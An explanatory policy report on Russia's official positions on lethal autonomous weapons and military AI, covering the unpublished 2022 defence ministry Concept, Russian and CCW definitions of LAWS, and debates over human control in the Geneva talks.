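# Russian defence ministry views on AI weapons and the human role

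## Who speaks for Russia on AI weapons, and in what legal setting?

Russia builds drones, ground robots and missiles that operate partly without human control, and its armed forces want artificial intelligence (AI) to do more of the work. Since 2014 Russian diplomats have also taken part in talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are roughly weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States still dispute the exact definition. Russian officials, both in the military and at the Geneva talks, say that people must keep control over such weapons, but how binding that statement is depends on who makes it. In 2022 Russia adopted a policy document called a "Concept" (the 2022 Concept), which covers how its armed forces develop and use weapons systems with AI technologies. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the foreign ministry rather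 than the defence ministry, whose soldiers have to apply it.

### Ministries, staffs and journals

The defence ministry orders AI weapons, pays for their development and sets the rules under which troops use them. The General Staff, a part of the ministry, plans operations and directs the forces. Regulations and orders from either one bind Russian officers and would be the best evidence of who has to approve a strike, but few of them become public. Zysk (2023) notes in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a study of Russian military AI, that many of the strategies and policy papers remain secret, apparently including the 2022 Concept. Russia's national code of ethics for AI is no substitute, because it contains only recommendations and covers only civilian uses.

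The defence ministry's public statements are mostly about equipment and organisation. In 2021 it created a department for AI technologies, whose head wanted a database of promising technologies for his staff to assess. Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* lists the ministry's priorities as AI in drone control, swarms, and formations that mix crewed and uncrewed machines, and research into the consequences of using AI in combat. According to Nadibaidze's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, said in 2021 that Russia had begun to produce combat robots able to wage war autonomously. His statement was official, but it gave officers no rule on who may switch a robot into such a mode, or against which targets.

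The foreign ministry speaks for the state abroad. Its delegates make statements and submit papers at the UN and in Geneva in the name of the Russian Federation. These papers give the national position, and other governments can quote them back to Russia. In October 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) referred UN member states to Russia's written contribution of that year for a detailed account of its views on military AI.

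Diplomats write for other diplomats, though. In a working paper of 2021 the Russian Federation declared itself committed to human control over LAWS, however advanced they become, and left the forms of that control to each state. A negotiator can use such a sentence. A battery commander can do nothing with it. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an analysis from the US military academy at West Point, describes the Geneva talks as the cleanest and most continuous record of Russia's arguments. It is a record of arguments, and what the army does with its weapons is a separate matter. (There is also a trap in the names. The Andrey Belousov who wrote to the chair of the Geneva talks in 2022 was an ambassador. The Andrei Belousov who became defence minister in 2024 is an economist.)

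Officers also write in military journals, above all *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), a defence ministry periodical. Its contributors argue about future wars and propose ways to fight them, but nobody has to act on what they write. CNA's *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022) is an American collection of such articles, all from the months after the invasion of Ukraine. A lieutenant general, a major general and a colonel wrote the opening article, on how the content of war is changing, and the CNA analysts found that it reflects much of the thinking among Russian military writers. It is therefore good evidence of what senior officers consider sensible, but poor evidence that the ministry has adopted any of it.

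Sometimes a proposal even suggests that current policy is the opposite of what it recommends. Nadibaidze cites a February 2019 Interfax report in which a defence ministry research institute proposed allowing Russian combat robots to attack, which suggests that they were not allowed to at the time.

Other prominent Russians have also commented on these issues. Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of the Security Council, called in 2019 for rules on military uses of new technology, and Dmitry Medvedev, its deputy chairman, wanted in 2021 to restrict some uses of AI. But Russian diplomats in the same years opposed any binding instrument on LAWS. Managers of state arms companies such as Rostec also discuss the human role, and they have a commercial interest in selling weapons. It is therefore risky to attribute a single view to Russia.

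### Automation, autonomy and AI

A loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that searches for or waits over a target and destroys itself in striking it, can be automated or autonomous. If its crew enters the coordinates of a bridge and the drone flies there and explodes, it is automated, because it follows a script and anyone who knows the script can predict what it will do. If the crew instead gives it an area of ten kilometres by ten and the task of hitting tanks, it is autonomous, because it has to work out which objects are tanks and which tank to strike. Nadibaidze makes a similar distinction between an automated machine, which works through a fixed sequence of actions or rules, and an autonomous one, which performs a human's task without detailed rules and is therefore harder to predict.

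AI is a family of techniques and one of several ways to make a weapon autonomous. Software that has learned from thousands of photographs to tell a tank from a tractor could guide a tank-hunting drone. But a munition that dives at any radar whose signal matches a stored list also picks its own target, without machine learning. AI can also be used for decision support, in which no weapon acts on its own. Software may gather reports, forecast enemy movements or propose targets, and the commander formally decides.

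Zysk explains that Russian authors use *avtomatizatsiya* (automation) for remotely controlled and even semi-autonomous weapons, and reserve *intellektualizatsiya* for machine learning and related techniques. A Russian article on "automated" weapons may therefore concern systems that an English-speaking reader would call partly autonomous. A Russian military dictionary that Zysk cites also defines AI broadly to include not only analysing data and preparing recommendations, but also automatically creating and issuing commands, which goes well beyond decision support.

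### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe an attack as a loop of finding a target, deciding, striking, checking the result and starting again. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot strike until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", the weapon strikes unless a person watching stops it in time. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can intervene once the weapon is under way.

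The tank-hunting drone might send its crew a picture and wait for approval, send the picture and dive after five seconds unless somebody presses a button, or dive without sending anything. The arrangement can also change during a flight, since an enemy who jams the radio link may force the crew out of the loop, whether or not their superiors planned for that.

None of this settles whether a human decides on each strike or only on the launch. Somebody always decides to launch. A commander might send a drone into an area where he expects tanks, and twenty minutes later it dives at one particular vehicle, perhaps with an ambulance now standing beside it. Unless a person looked at that vehicle, nobody decided to strike it. An official who promises that "a human decides on the use of force" could mean either decision, but the promise is much stronger if it covers each strike.

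In 2019 remarks that Nadibaidze quotes, Sergei Abramov, an industrial director at Rostec, said that many weapons the company was developing could select a target, but that much still depended on the operator. He said that a person who switches the machine to a fully autonomous mode must be 100% certain that the target is right. This is a demanding requirement, because the operator must be sure, when switching modes, about a choice that the machine may make afterwards.

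The newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* described a Russian experiment in 2021 in which a drone found a target and passed the coordinates to a ground vehicle, which would then decide whether to attack. In Nadibaidze's retelling, a human operator could follow everything through the machines' cameras. It is similarly unclear here whether he could only watch or could also have stopped the vehicle, which would have put him on the loop.

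Outsiders often cannot tell after an attack whether a weapon was in autonomous mode. A 2021 UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions had been set to select and attack targets on their own in Libya, and newspapers around the world reported the first use of a "killer robot". Nadibaidze notes that it remains unclear whether the Kargu-2 was operating autonomously during the attack.

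### The law and the Geneva talks

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how wars are fought. Those who plan and carry out attacks must distinguish civilians from military targets, refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. These duties predate AI and fall on people, whatever weapon they use. Autonomy changes how well a commander can foresee what the weapon will hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in IHL, takes up this point in an August 2026 working paper. The ICRC (2026) says a proposed ban on using LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit would put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

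Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this Article 36 review itself and has no duty to publish the result, so outsiders can rarely tell how strict the review was. In 2023 the Geneva group encouraged states to voluntarily exchange good practice on these reviews, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

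The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states as of 2026. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss LAWS. Every member state may send a delegation, and diplomats do most of the talking.

The GGE works by consensus, a rule that the CCW's members restated in the *Final report* (2019) of their Meeting of the High Contracting Parties. In practice, this means that Russia, like each of the 127 other members, can block a text by objecting. Agreed sentences tend to have little substance because they must be acceptable both to governments that want a ban and to governments that want no new rules at all.

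In 2024 Russia told the UN that moving discussion of AI weapons to another forum would be counterproductive, and in 2025 it called the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) the optimal place for it. The reason it gives is that the group balances humanitarian concerns against the legitimate defence interests of states. Russia probably also values being able to veto the group's decisions.

The group's current task is to formulate, again by consensus, elements of an "instrument". Its members have not decided whether this would be a treaty, a declaration or something else. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* lists two sessions for 2026, on 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September. The group's mandate ends the same year. The monitoring group Reaching Critical Will reported that the chair hoped to send a finished text to the CCW's Review Conference in November. The draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling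 text* (2025) provisionally describes LAWS as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. It also warns that no part of the text has consensus until all of it does.

### The eleven guiding principles of 2019

All CCW members have accepted one short text on the human role, a set of eleven guiding principles. According to HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, the GGE affirmed ten of them in 2018 and the eleventh in 2019, and the yearly meeting of member states then endorsed the whole set. The eleventh concerns the interaction between humans and machines. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the group also dropped the word "possible" that year, which had qualified the principles until then. The principles are political and create no new legal duty. Under their preamble, they guide the group's further work "without prejudice to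 the result of future discussions".

Several of the principles bear on responsibility:

- Humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle (principle b).
- Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with international law. It may take various forms and come at various stages of the life cycle, depending on the operational context and on what the weapon can do (principle c).
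- States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control" (principle d).

Under the other principles, IHL applies in full, states still have a duty of legal review, and they should assess risks and guard against hackers and terrorists. States should also consider how the technology might help uphold IHL, avoid describing machines as people, and avoid hindering peaceful technology. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue.

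The principles do not require a person to approve each strike. Under principle (c), a state could place the human role in design, testing or planning. The tank-hunting drone that sends nothing back to its crew might comply, provided a commander in a proper chain of command launched it and the attack was otherwise lawful.

Richard Moyes made a related complaint in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), published by Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article. He pointed out that "operational context" could mean one specific operation or merely that the system will be used at sea. He did see some use in principle (d). Many critics say that autonomous weapons must leave a gap in which nobody is accountable, but the principle implies that such gaps come from how people organise command and can therefore be fixed.

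Moyes worried more about a commander who is formally accountable but not reasonably responsible for the result, because the commander's own institution has authorised a weapon with too much freedom of action. He argued that as armies get used to such weapons, responsibility may spread through the system until no one holds it. The principles contain no answer to this. Even so, the Lieber Institute observes that Russia has made them and its own March 2024 working paper foundations of its position.

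## What is the defence ministry's 2022 Concept, and how much of it is public?

The guiding principles leave each government to decide what the human role means for its own troops. The 2022 Concept is the obvious place to look for Russia's decision, but its text does not appear to be public. Web searches for its title in Russian and English found neither the text nor an official summary. Outsiders have only the title, the year, and a few remarks by people who may not have read it.

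### One sentence in a UN submission

The Concept's title comes from a paper on military AI that Russia's diplomats sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025. The title calls it a concept of the armed forces' activities in developing and using "weapons systems with AI technologies", and the English version follows the Russian almost word for word. The diplomats dated the Concept's adoption to 2022 but gave no day, month, order number or signatory.

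The sentence about the Concept comes at the end of a paragraph on IHL. Russia first calls strict compliance with IHL one of its priorities. It then says that its forces follow the IHL norms in federal and departmental legal acts, and that official documents and training programmes for all categories of personnel cover IHL, including for new types of weapons. (For "official documents", the unofficial English translation has "administrative documents", but the Russian phrase is closer to "orders and directives".) The paragraph doesn't explain how the Concept relates to any of this. The Concept may be one of the instructions on IHL, as its placement suggests, or it may be a plan for equipping the army that has little to do with law.

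The next paragraph gives similarly little detail. In it, Russia claims that its legislation takes full account of the 2019 guiding principles, but does not name any law.

Russian diplomats do not always mention the Concept when they write about military AI. It does not appear in Russia's 2024 submission on LAWS or in the nine-page working paper on military AI that the Russian Federation (2026) submitted in June, although the working paper refers readers to the 2025 paper for Russia's principled approach.

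### Who approved it, and what kind of document it is

Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, write that the defence ministry adopted the Concept. They rely on Shakirov's bibliography of Russian writing on AI and nuclear forces, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), compiled for the European Leadership Network. Anonymous study notes on Shakirov's paper, on the student website Knowt, add that Sergei Shoigu approved the "(non-public)" Concept as defence minister. All of this goes back to Shakirov's paper, so it amounts to one source, and anonymous study notes are weak evidence. Still, one would expect a defence minister to approve a policy for the armed forces.

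The Concept's legal force is unknown. In Russian government practice, a *kontseptsiya* usually sets out aims and principles, which orders, manuals and budgets then turn into requirements. Zysk lists two earlier ones from 2014, on developing and using combat robots up to 2025 and on using military robotic systems up to 2030, and says they were meant to speed up the development of such robots. If the 2022 Concept is similar, it is probably a plan at least as much as a set of restrictions. The minister could have made it binding on officers in the order approving it, but no such order is public.

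The Concept's scope is also not entirely clear. Puranen and Kukkola describe it as a concept for AI use in the armed forces, but its title covers only weapons systems. Decision-support software is not obviously a weapons system, so the Concept may not cover it, even though such software can influence a decision to strike as much as anything inside the munition.

### Does it set rules on accountability?

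Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge, makes the most specific claim about the Concept's contents. In an April 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, he writes that it sets out "internal guidelines for human accountability" in AI-enabled platforms, but he quotes no clause and describes no procedure. Because his next sentence is about the national AI strategy, which is public, readers could easily assume that he is summarising both documents from their texts.

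Mako may be right. Russia mentioned the Concept in a passage on international humanitarian law, and in the same submission it told the UN that the official who orders the use of an AI weapon is responsible for it. The defence ministry plausibly wrote something similar for its own officers. But Mako states this as a fact, when it is a guess about a military document based on a diplomatic one.

Puranen and Kukkola suggest a different reading. They write that the state declared AI a priority of its armaments programme in 2021, that Putin has repeatedly demanded more AI in military applications, and that the ministry "consequently" adopted the Concept. This implies that the Concept is mainly about getting AI into weapons, with accountability a side issue if it comes up at all. They are also inferring from context. The Concept's title fits both readings, because it covers development as well as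 use.

The Azure Forum commentary of May 2023 reports that the ministry treats a human in the loop as a guiding approach to research and development. This is relevant to what engineers build, but it does not settle how troops may use the weapons. A weapon built with an approval button can still have a mode that bypasses it, and somebody has to decide when troops may use that mode.

Andrei Belousov, Shoigu's successor as defence minister, has told graduates of military academies that "behind every algorithm and machine, there is a human being". According to the state news agency TASS, he concluded that managing personnel remains a basic skill for officers. He was talking about leadership and did not say who approves a strike, though out of context the quotation could be mistaken for a promise about human control.

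### The AI department

The ministry said more about its new AI department than about the Concept. Buchaniec (2022) reports that Mikhail Osyko, a member of Russia's Military-Industrial Commission, announced the plan for the department in May 2021 and said it would have its own budget. That announcement may be why some accounts date the department to 2021. Alexander Osadchuk, head of the ministry's main department for innovative development, announced on 17 August 2022 that the ministry had set it up. He said its purpose was to intensify work on AI for creating weapons and military equipment.

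The department was already at work by then. It ran a review of AI projects at various stages of readiness, with panel discussions and posters, at the Army-2022 arms show near Moscow from 15 to 18 August, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov took part in the examination of innovative projects using AI* (2022).

Its chief, Vasily Yelistratov, also spoke to reporters at the show. In TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022), he said that feedback from the troops in Ukraine was helping to make weapons "more efficient and smarter". A few days later, in TASS's *Russian defense ministry introducing AI technologies in army* (2022), he called AI a cross-cutting technology present in all weapons, especially high-precision ones. If he meant that literally, a policy on weapons systems with AI technologies would apply to nearly everything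 the army fires. He was probably using the term loosely, and the Concept probably has a narrower definition that outsiders cannot see.

Neither Osadchuk's announcement, as Buchaniec reports it, nor Yelistratov's first interview mentions the Concept. The month of its adoption is unknown, so it is unclear whether the Concept led to the department's creation or the department drafted the Concept. In their public statements, officials said they wanted the department to help deliver better weapons sooner, and they did not give it the job of restraining how those weapons are used.

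### Putin's call and the armaments plans

On 21 December 2022 Putin addressed the ministry's leadership at its annual board meeting. According to TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (2022), he said that the command and communication system needed improvement and the army should use AI more actively "at all levels of decision-making". He added that recent experience had shown that the most efficient weapons operate quickly and almost automatically.

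Putin's first remark is about how staffs and commanders work, and is compatible with a human making every decision. In the second, he praises weapons for needing little from a human. TASS's short report contains no condition about human approval that would connect the two. According to Zysk, Putin also called on this occasion for a wide range of uncrewed vehicles that use AI to find and strike targets, including in swarms, and for linking them in a single reconnaissance network. As commander-in-chief, he set a direction for the ministry, but his remarks were too general for an officer to learn from them what he may do.

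Shoigu passed the message on within weeks. Roshchina (2023), in *Shoigu wants to introduce artificial intelligence into Russian army*, reports that he told the military leadership on a conference call that the army would make active use of AI, and that he presented plans for the nuclear forces and the enlistment offices in the same speech.

Long-term procurement had been moving towards AI since before the Concept. In November 2021, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence may cause breakthrough to improve weapons' parameters*, Putin gave AI top priority in creating hypersonic and other future weapons, while the defence ministry prepared data for the next armaments programme. In August 2024, Defense News (2024) reported that officials had presented a ten-year defence plan with a section on AI but had not stated its budget. The plan was probably an early version of the armaments programme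 for 2027–2036, though the report does not say which years it covers.

Defense News also reported that developers were working on an AI control capability for the S-500 air-defence system to assess threats and predict the damage from a ballistic missile attack. Yelistratov said that equipment coming back from Ukraine for repair was getting remotely controlled weapon mounts and automatic target tracking. Sergei Smyslov, an independent defence industry expert in Russia, expected the industry to use AI in fast-moving products "where errors are not so critical", such as missile defence, artillery shells and drones.

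The same report raises doubts about whether the ministry can build such weapons itself, since the best graduates tend to avoid its research institutes. Much of the work therefore goes through state companies such as Rostec and through the Era Foundation, which looks for technology in private firms and universities. This limits what even a strict Concept could achieve, because a policy on the activities of the armed forces would presumably reach outside developers only through the ministry's contracts and acceptance tests.

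TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (2025) reports that the parameters of the 2027–2036 programme were ready for Putin's endorsement by December 2025. The Kremlin promised wide use of innovative technologies, including AI, and listed as priorities nuclear forces, space, air defence, communications, electronic warfare, uncrewed systems and weapons based on new principles. It did not mention the human role in this outline. A procurement plan would not necessarily cover that subject, but the omission means that the plans cannot substitute for the unpublished Concept.

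### The ministry has published such a document before

In 2011 the defence ministry published its "Conceptual Views on the Activities of the Armed Forces of the Russian Federation in the Information Space", whose title follows the same pattern as the 2022 Concept's. The 2011 document defined terms such as "information war" and listed principles for the forces, beginning with legality. It also set out rules for preventing and settling conflicts. Because it was public, foreign governments could read and dispute its contents.

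The 2011 document contains little about how Russia would attack other countries' networks, which is what outsiders would most have liked to see. But its publication shows that the ministry can release general principles while withholding operational details. The document even listed exchanging national concepts on security in the information space as one way for states to build confidence in one another.

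Russian diplomats now use similar language about AI weapons. In the 2025 submission, they described exchanging information on practical measures to implement the guiding principles as a way to strengthen confidence and transparency. But in the June 2026 working paper, they insisted that states share information about military AI only voluntarily. They also want regulation of the practical questions to remain up to each state.

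### What a secret rule can assure

If the minister made the Concept binding, the army can apply it without publishing it. Instructors can teach it, and a superior can punish an officer who ignores it. Armies commonly keep operational rules secret, with good reason, because an enemy who knows what a drone is allowed to do after it loses contact with its operator also knows what he gains by jamming the link.

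Foreign governments learn very little from it, however. The Concept might require the crew of the tank-hunting drone to approve each strike, or it might let the drone strike without their approval as long as an officer has marked out the area. Everything Russia has told the UN about the Concept fits either version. The ministry could also switch from the first version to the second, perhaps because jamming had made approval impractical, without anyone abroad being able to tell.

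The text would also matter after a strike went wrong. If the drone hit an ambulance, an investigator who had the Concept could check whether the crew had followed the ministry's rules. The crew would have to explain themselves if they had broken the rules, and the people who wrote the rules would have to do so if the crew had followed them. Without the text, the investigator can only judge the strike by IHL, which applied before the Concept existed.

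The sentence in the 2025 submission is still useful because it puts Russia on record that the document exists, so other delegations can now ask about it by name. They might first ask what it allows a weapon to do after losing contact with its operator.

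## Which weapons does Russia call autonomous, and which does it leave out?

The 2022 Concept covers "weapons systems with AI technologies", a term Russia has not defined for the UN. Russian diplomats have defined LAWS, apparently by narrowing a definition that the defence ministry used for its own equipment. Their definition excludes many weapons that an ordinary reader would call autonomous, probably including loitering munitions.

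### From the defence ministry's definition to the diplomats'

Russia's 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions*, contains four working definitions from the defence ministry. The ministry defined an "autonomous weapons system" as unmanned equipment, other than a munition, that performs military and support tasks by remote control, autonomously or by a mixture of the two. A robot that a soldier steers by radio throughout would therefore count as autonomous. It would also count as "semi-autonomous", the ministry's term for robotic military equipment that needs an operator. The other two definitions cover undersea vehicles and spacecraft, and even a crewed spacecraft is "autonomous" if it works without help from the ground.

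These definitions look like a way of sorting equipment. They would be of little use for restricting anything, because they put radio-controlled and self-directing weapons in the same category. It is unknown whether the 2022 Concept kept the definitions.

The diplomats did not propose their own definition of LAWS in 2018. They complained that the talks were speculative because no LAWS were in operation and states disagreed about what the term meant. They wanted to discuss only future systems with an "advanced" level of AI.

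In 2019, the Russian Federation proposed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in *Потенциальные возможности и ограничения военного применения смертоносных автономных систем вооружений*, a paper on their military uses and limits. Like the defence ministry's definition, it covers unmanned equipment for military and support tasks and excludes munitions. But it replaces the ministry's modes of control with a single condition, that the equipment operates "without any involvement of the operator". The paper also classes unmanned aerial vehicles as a particular case of highly automated systems, and therefore not as LAWS.

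The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) contains no full definition. Russia's diplomats used it to ask the group to limit itself to "fully autonomous military and dual-use systems". They also referred to existing systems with a high degree of "autonomy", where in 2019 they had written "automation", so it would be unwise to infer much from their choice between the two words. By 2024 they had returned to the 2019 definition almost word for word.

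### The 2024 definition, clause by clause

In its 2024 submission to the UN, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator".

"Fully autonomous" has no stated threshold and may just repeat the last clause. But many weapons can switch between remote control and acting alone, so a government could argue that such a weapon is never *fully* autonomous, even while it is acting alone.

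"Unmanned" means without a crew (the 2019 Russian text uses the word *bezekipazhnye*), so the term excludes a tank or warship with people inside, even if its computer finds the target and fires without them doing anything.

The Russian phrase of 2019, loosely translated as "other than ordnance", means "that are not munitions", which is the exclusion the defence ministry had already made. Some such clause is sensible, because without it an artillery shell might count as autonomous, since it has no crew and no operator does anything after it is fired. As written, however, the clause also excludes munitions that choose their own targets.

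"Intended for combat and support missions" describes a weapon's purpose. The definition contains nothing about selecting targets or killing people. The diplomats presumably meant combat or support, so under this wording an unarmed robot that hauls ammunition by itself would be a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS). In 2019 they listed some possible uses of LAWS: destroying military facilities, guarding nuclear plants and dams, eliminating terrorist groups and protecting civilians.

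"Without any involvement of the operator" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret. If involvement includes planning the mission or ordering the launch, no weapon qualifies, because the diplomats wrote in 2018 that an autonomous system cannot work without a human behind it. So they probably mean involvement after the launch. But in the same 2024 submission they want every LAWS to allow intervention by a human operator or by an upper-level control system, which can change the weapon's mode or switch it off. They also recommend that an operator continuously monitor the weapon and be able to end its mission.

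None of the four papers makes clear whether a person who watches a weapon, ready to interfere, counts as involved. If so, a weapon that follows Russia's advice is not a LAWS. If only actual interference counts, the weapon is a LAWS until someone interferes.

### Five requirements, and the quarrel over functions

In the 2024 submission Russia also set five requirements for any definition:

- It should describe the types of weapons it covers and some important aspects of their use.
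- It should allow for future LAWS as well as present ideas of them.
- Scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists should all be able to understand it in the same way.
- Nobody should be able to read it as a limit on technological progress or on peaceful research into robotics and AI.
- It should not define LAWS by their functions only.

Russia's own definition falls well short of the first requirement because it names no type of weapon and hardly mentions use. The fourth requirement concerns consequences, so even a perfectly clear definition would fail it if somebody could use that definition to slow down research.

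The fifth is the most contested, because autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do, which is pick a target and attack it. The diplomats gave three reasons against this in 2018. A functional definition would include highly automated weapons that armies already have. It would also signal that people want to take these functions back from machines, which sometimes perform them better. And its supporters, they said, forget that humans set the functions through algorithms.

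The first reason is accurate, but it persuades only people who already want those weapons left out. The third is true of all software and doesn't establish who chose the tank that the drone hit.

The second reason does not follow, and the United States is a counterexample. Like Russia, it prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Yet its military defines autonomous weapons by function so as to include existing ones. In its submission under the same UN resolution, the United States explained that the definition should cover weapons like Aegis and Phalanx, ship-defence systems that navies have used for decades "without controversy". A government can therefore call a weapon autonomous and still consider it acceptable. The United States added that its definition does not depend on how sophisticated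 the machine is and so will not become obsolete, which roughly meets Russia's second requirement.

### Why Russia wants existing systems left alone

In 2019, 2024 and 2025, Russian diplomats told other states in nearly the same words not to put existing highly automated systems in a "special" category needing immediate restrictions and bans. They argued that automation lets these weapons cope with a fast-changing battle while remaining accurate and discriminating, and that the weapons therefore comply with IHL. In 2018 they had illustrated this by comparing guided and unguided bombs dropped on the same target.

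The example supports less than they want. A guided bomb is better at hitting a target that a person has chosen, which is a real humanitarian gain. But this doesn't show that a machine is good at choosing targets, which is what worries people about autonomous weapons.

The critics' main answer is that a definition can include a system without prohibiting it. States would decide on prohibitions in another part of the text. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that several delegations stressed this point and that France wanted the group's description of LAWS to stay wide. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, likewise wants states to discuss bans and positive duties across a wide range of systems.

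This answer is correct but incomplete, because Russia's worry also has a basis. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as a tank but not an ordinary house that soldiers have occupied. If states accepted that proposal, an existing weapon that fell under the definition would lose some of its present uses. Russia could oppose that particular restriction instead of the definition, but keeping the weapon out of the category is easier.

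The word "existing" also affects which weapons Russia leaves out, because Russia has attached no date or list to it. If it means whatever weapons armies have when the diplomats speak, a new weapon falls outside the special category once it enters service. Russia has not declared this as a policy, but it would be the effect if diplomats kept repeating the sentence while the arsenal changed.

### The wider category of 2025

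In 2025 the UN asked states about AI in the military domain instead of LAWS, and the Russian diplomats changed their terms to match. Their submission that year is about "weapons systems and military equipment with AI technologies". They kept all five requirements, with the new term in place of LAWS, and the sentence on highly automated systems, but this time they offered no definition of their own.

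The new category is defined by the technology a weapon uses, whereas LAWS are defined by the absence of an operator. The new category is wider, but it may not include every LAWS. A drone that recognises tanks with machine learning, sends its crew a picture and waits for approval to attack is not a LAWS, but it is presumably a weapons system with AI technologies. The same is true of a crewed tank with similar software. A robot that attacks on its own by following simple fixed rules might be a LAWS without containing any AI.

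The 2025 submission also does not exclude munitions. The 2022 Concept has the same term in its title. If the defence ministry understands the term in the same way, its internal rules may apply to loitering munitions that the diplomats leave out of LAWS, though this inference rests only on the shared term.

The foreign ministry also uses the lack of agreed definitions as a reason to delay talks on additional regulation of military AI. In an Interfax interview of 18 October 2026, *Олег Постников*, Oleg Postnikov, head of the ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, said that states must agree on terminology before those talks can begin. He wanted them to start with the meaning of "artificial intelligence".

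### The group's working definition of September 2026

By then the Geneva group had agreed on a working definition of LAWS. Its drafts had always defined these weapons by what they can do. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the wording of November 2024 covered weapons able to "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a human user intervening in those tasks. By the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, a weapon had to do all three. That draft still covered a weapon if an operator had set the parameters of its targets, or if it could be used just to damage objects. Sari (2026) quotes another version from the chair, which also defines the weapons by what they "can" do.

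The wording remained unsettled almost to the end. UNODA (2026) lists a set of suggestions from the chair, dated 31 August, on this paragraph alone. Three days later, he asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 alone for now because it might still change, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, the chair explained for the record how the group understood the paragraph. He said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so a system's intended purpose and primary function make no difference. The group had considered proposals to include such criteria but had not adopted them. The United Nations' machine transcript of his remarks includes his explanation but only fragments of the paragraph itself.

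He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". A weapon is a LAWS if the crew gives it a class of targets, such as tanks, and it works out which objects to attack. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. The chair's contrast implies that a weapon sent against such a group is not a LAWS, at least in that attack.

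Russia's definition therefore depends on what a weapon is intended for, while the group's depends on what it can do. The chair also mentioned no exemption for munitions, and the December draft described a LAWS as a combination of "one or more weapons and technological components", which easily covers a loitering munition.

Postnikov nevertheless told Interfax that the report takes full account of Russian priorities and approaches, and he listed the working definition among its results. His claim is hard to reconcile with the chair's explanation, at least on the definition. Russia did keep the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will reports that Russia wanted this, as did China, India, Ukraine, the United States and others.

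Russia also gave up little by accepting the text. The report is not binding, and Turkey's delegate noted that the paragraph leaves future understandings open. States agreed in November to spend two years developing an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That gives Russia time to reintroduce its own wording.

### Three weapons under both definitions

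Russia's papers do not classify any of the weapons in the table by name, so all the results are inferences. The results for the group's definition are based on the December draft and the chair's explanation.

| Weapon | LAWS under Russia's 2024 definition? | LAWS under the group's 2026 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence system in automatic mode | Almost certainly not | Very likely |
| Loitering munition sent to find any tank in an area | Probably not | Very likely |
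| The same munition sent against a column its crew has identified | Probably not | Probably not |
| Armed ground robot whose operator can stop it | Unclear | Probably |

An air-defence system in automatic mode detects incoming missiles and fires at them without waiting for human approval. A land-based battery has a crew that switches the mode on and watches the screens, so it is not unmanned, and an operator is arguably involved. Even an unmanned gun mount would be one of the existing highly automated systems that Russia does not want restricted.

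Under the group's definition, the crew has only set a class of targets, such as anything fast and approaching, and the system chooses and attacks the individual targets. The definition applies even though the targets are missiles and not people. The capability test might even keep the system in the category while its crew operates it by hand. That would be odd, because the rule about specific groups depends on how people use the weapon in a particular attack. The chair replied that states should read the provisions together.

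Russia's wording matters most for loitering munitions. A loitering munition has no crew and may need no operator after launch, so it would be a LAWS if Russia did not exclude munitions. The Russian name is *barrazhiruyushchiy boyepripas*, literally "loitering munition", and the 2019 exclusion also uses the word *boyepripas*, so on a plain reading it covers this weapon. The 2019 paper gives a second ground for excluding it, as an unmanned aerial vehicle, but Russia did not repeat that point in 2024.

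The 2018 paper provides some evidence the other way. Its list of exclusions from the defence ministry's definitions covers unguided munitions, munitions that a human controls, mines and unexploded ordnance, but not munitions that find their own targets. Perhaps the ministry had simpler weapons in mind when it excluded munitions, but then the diplomats should have written that.

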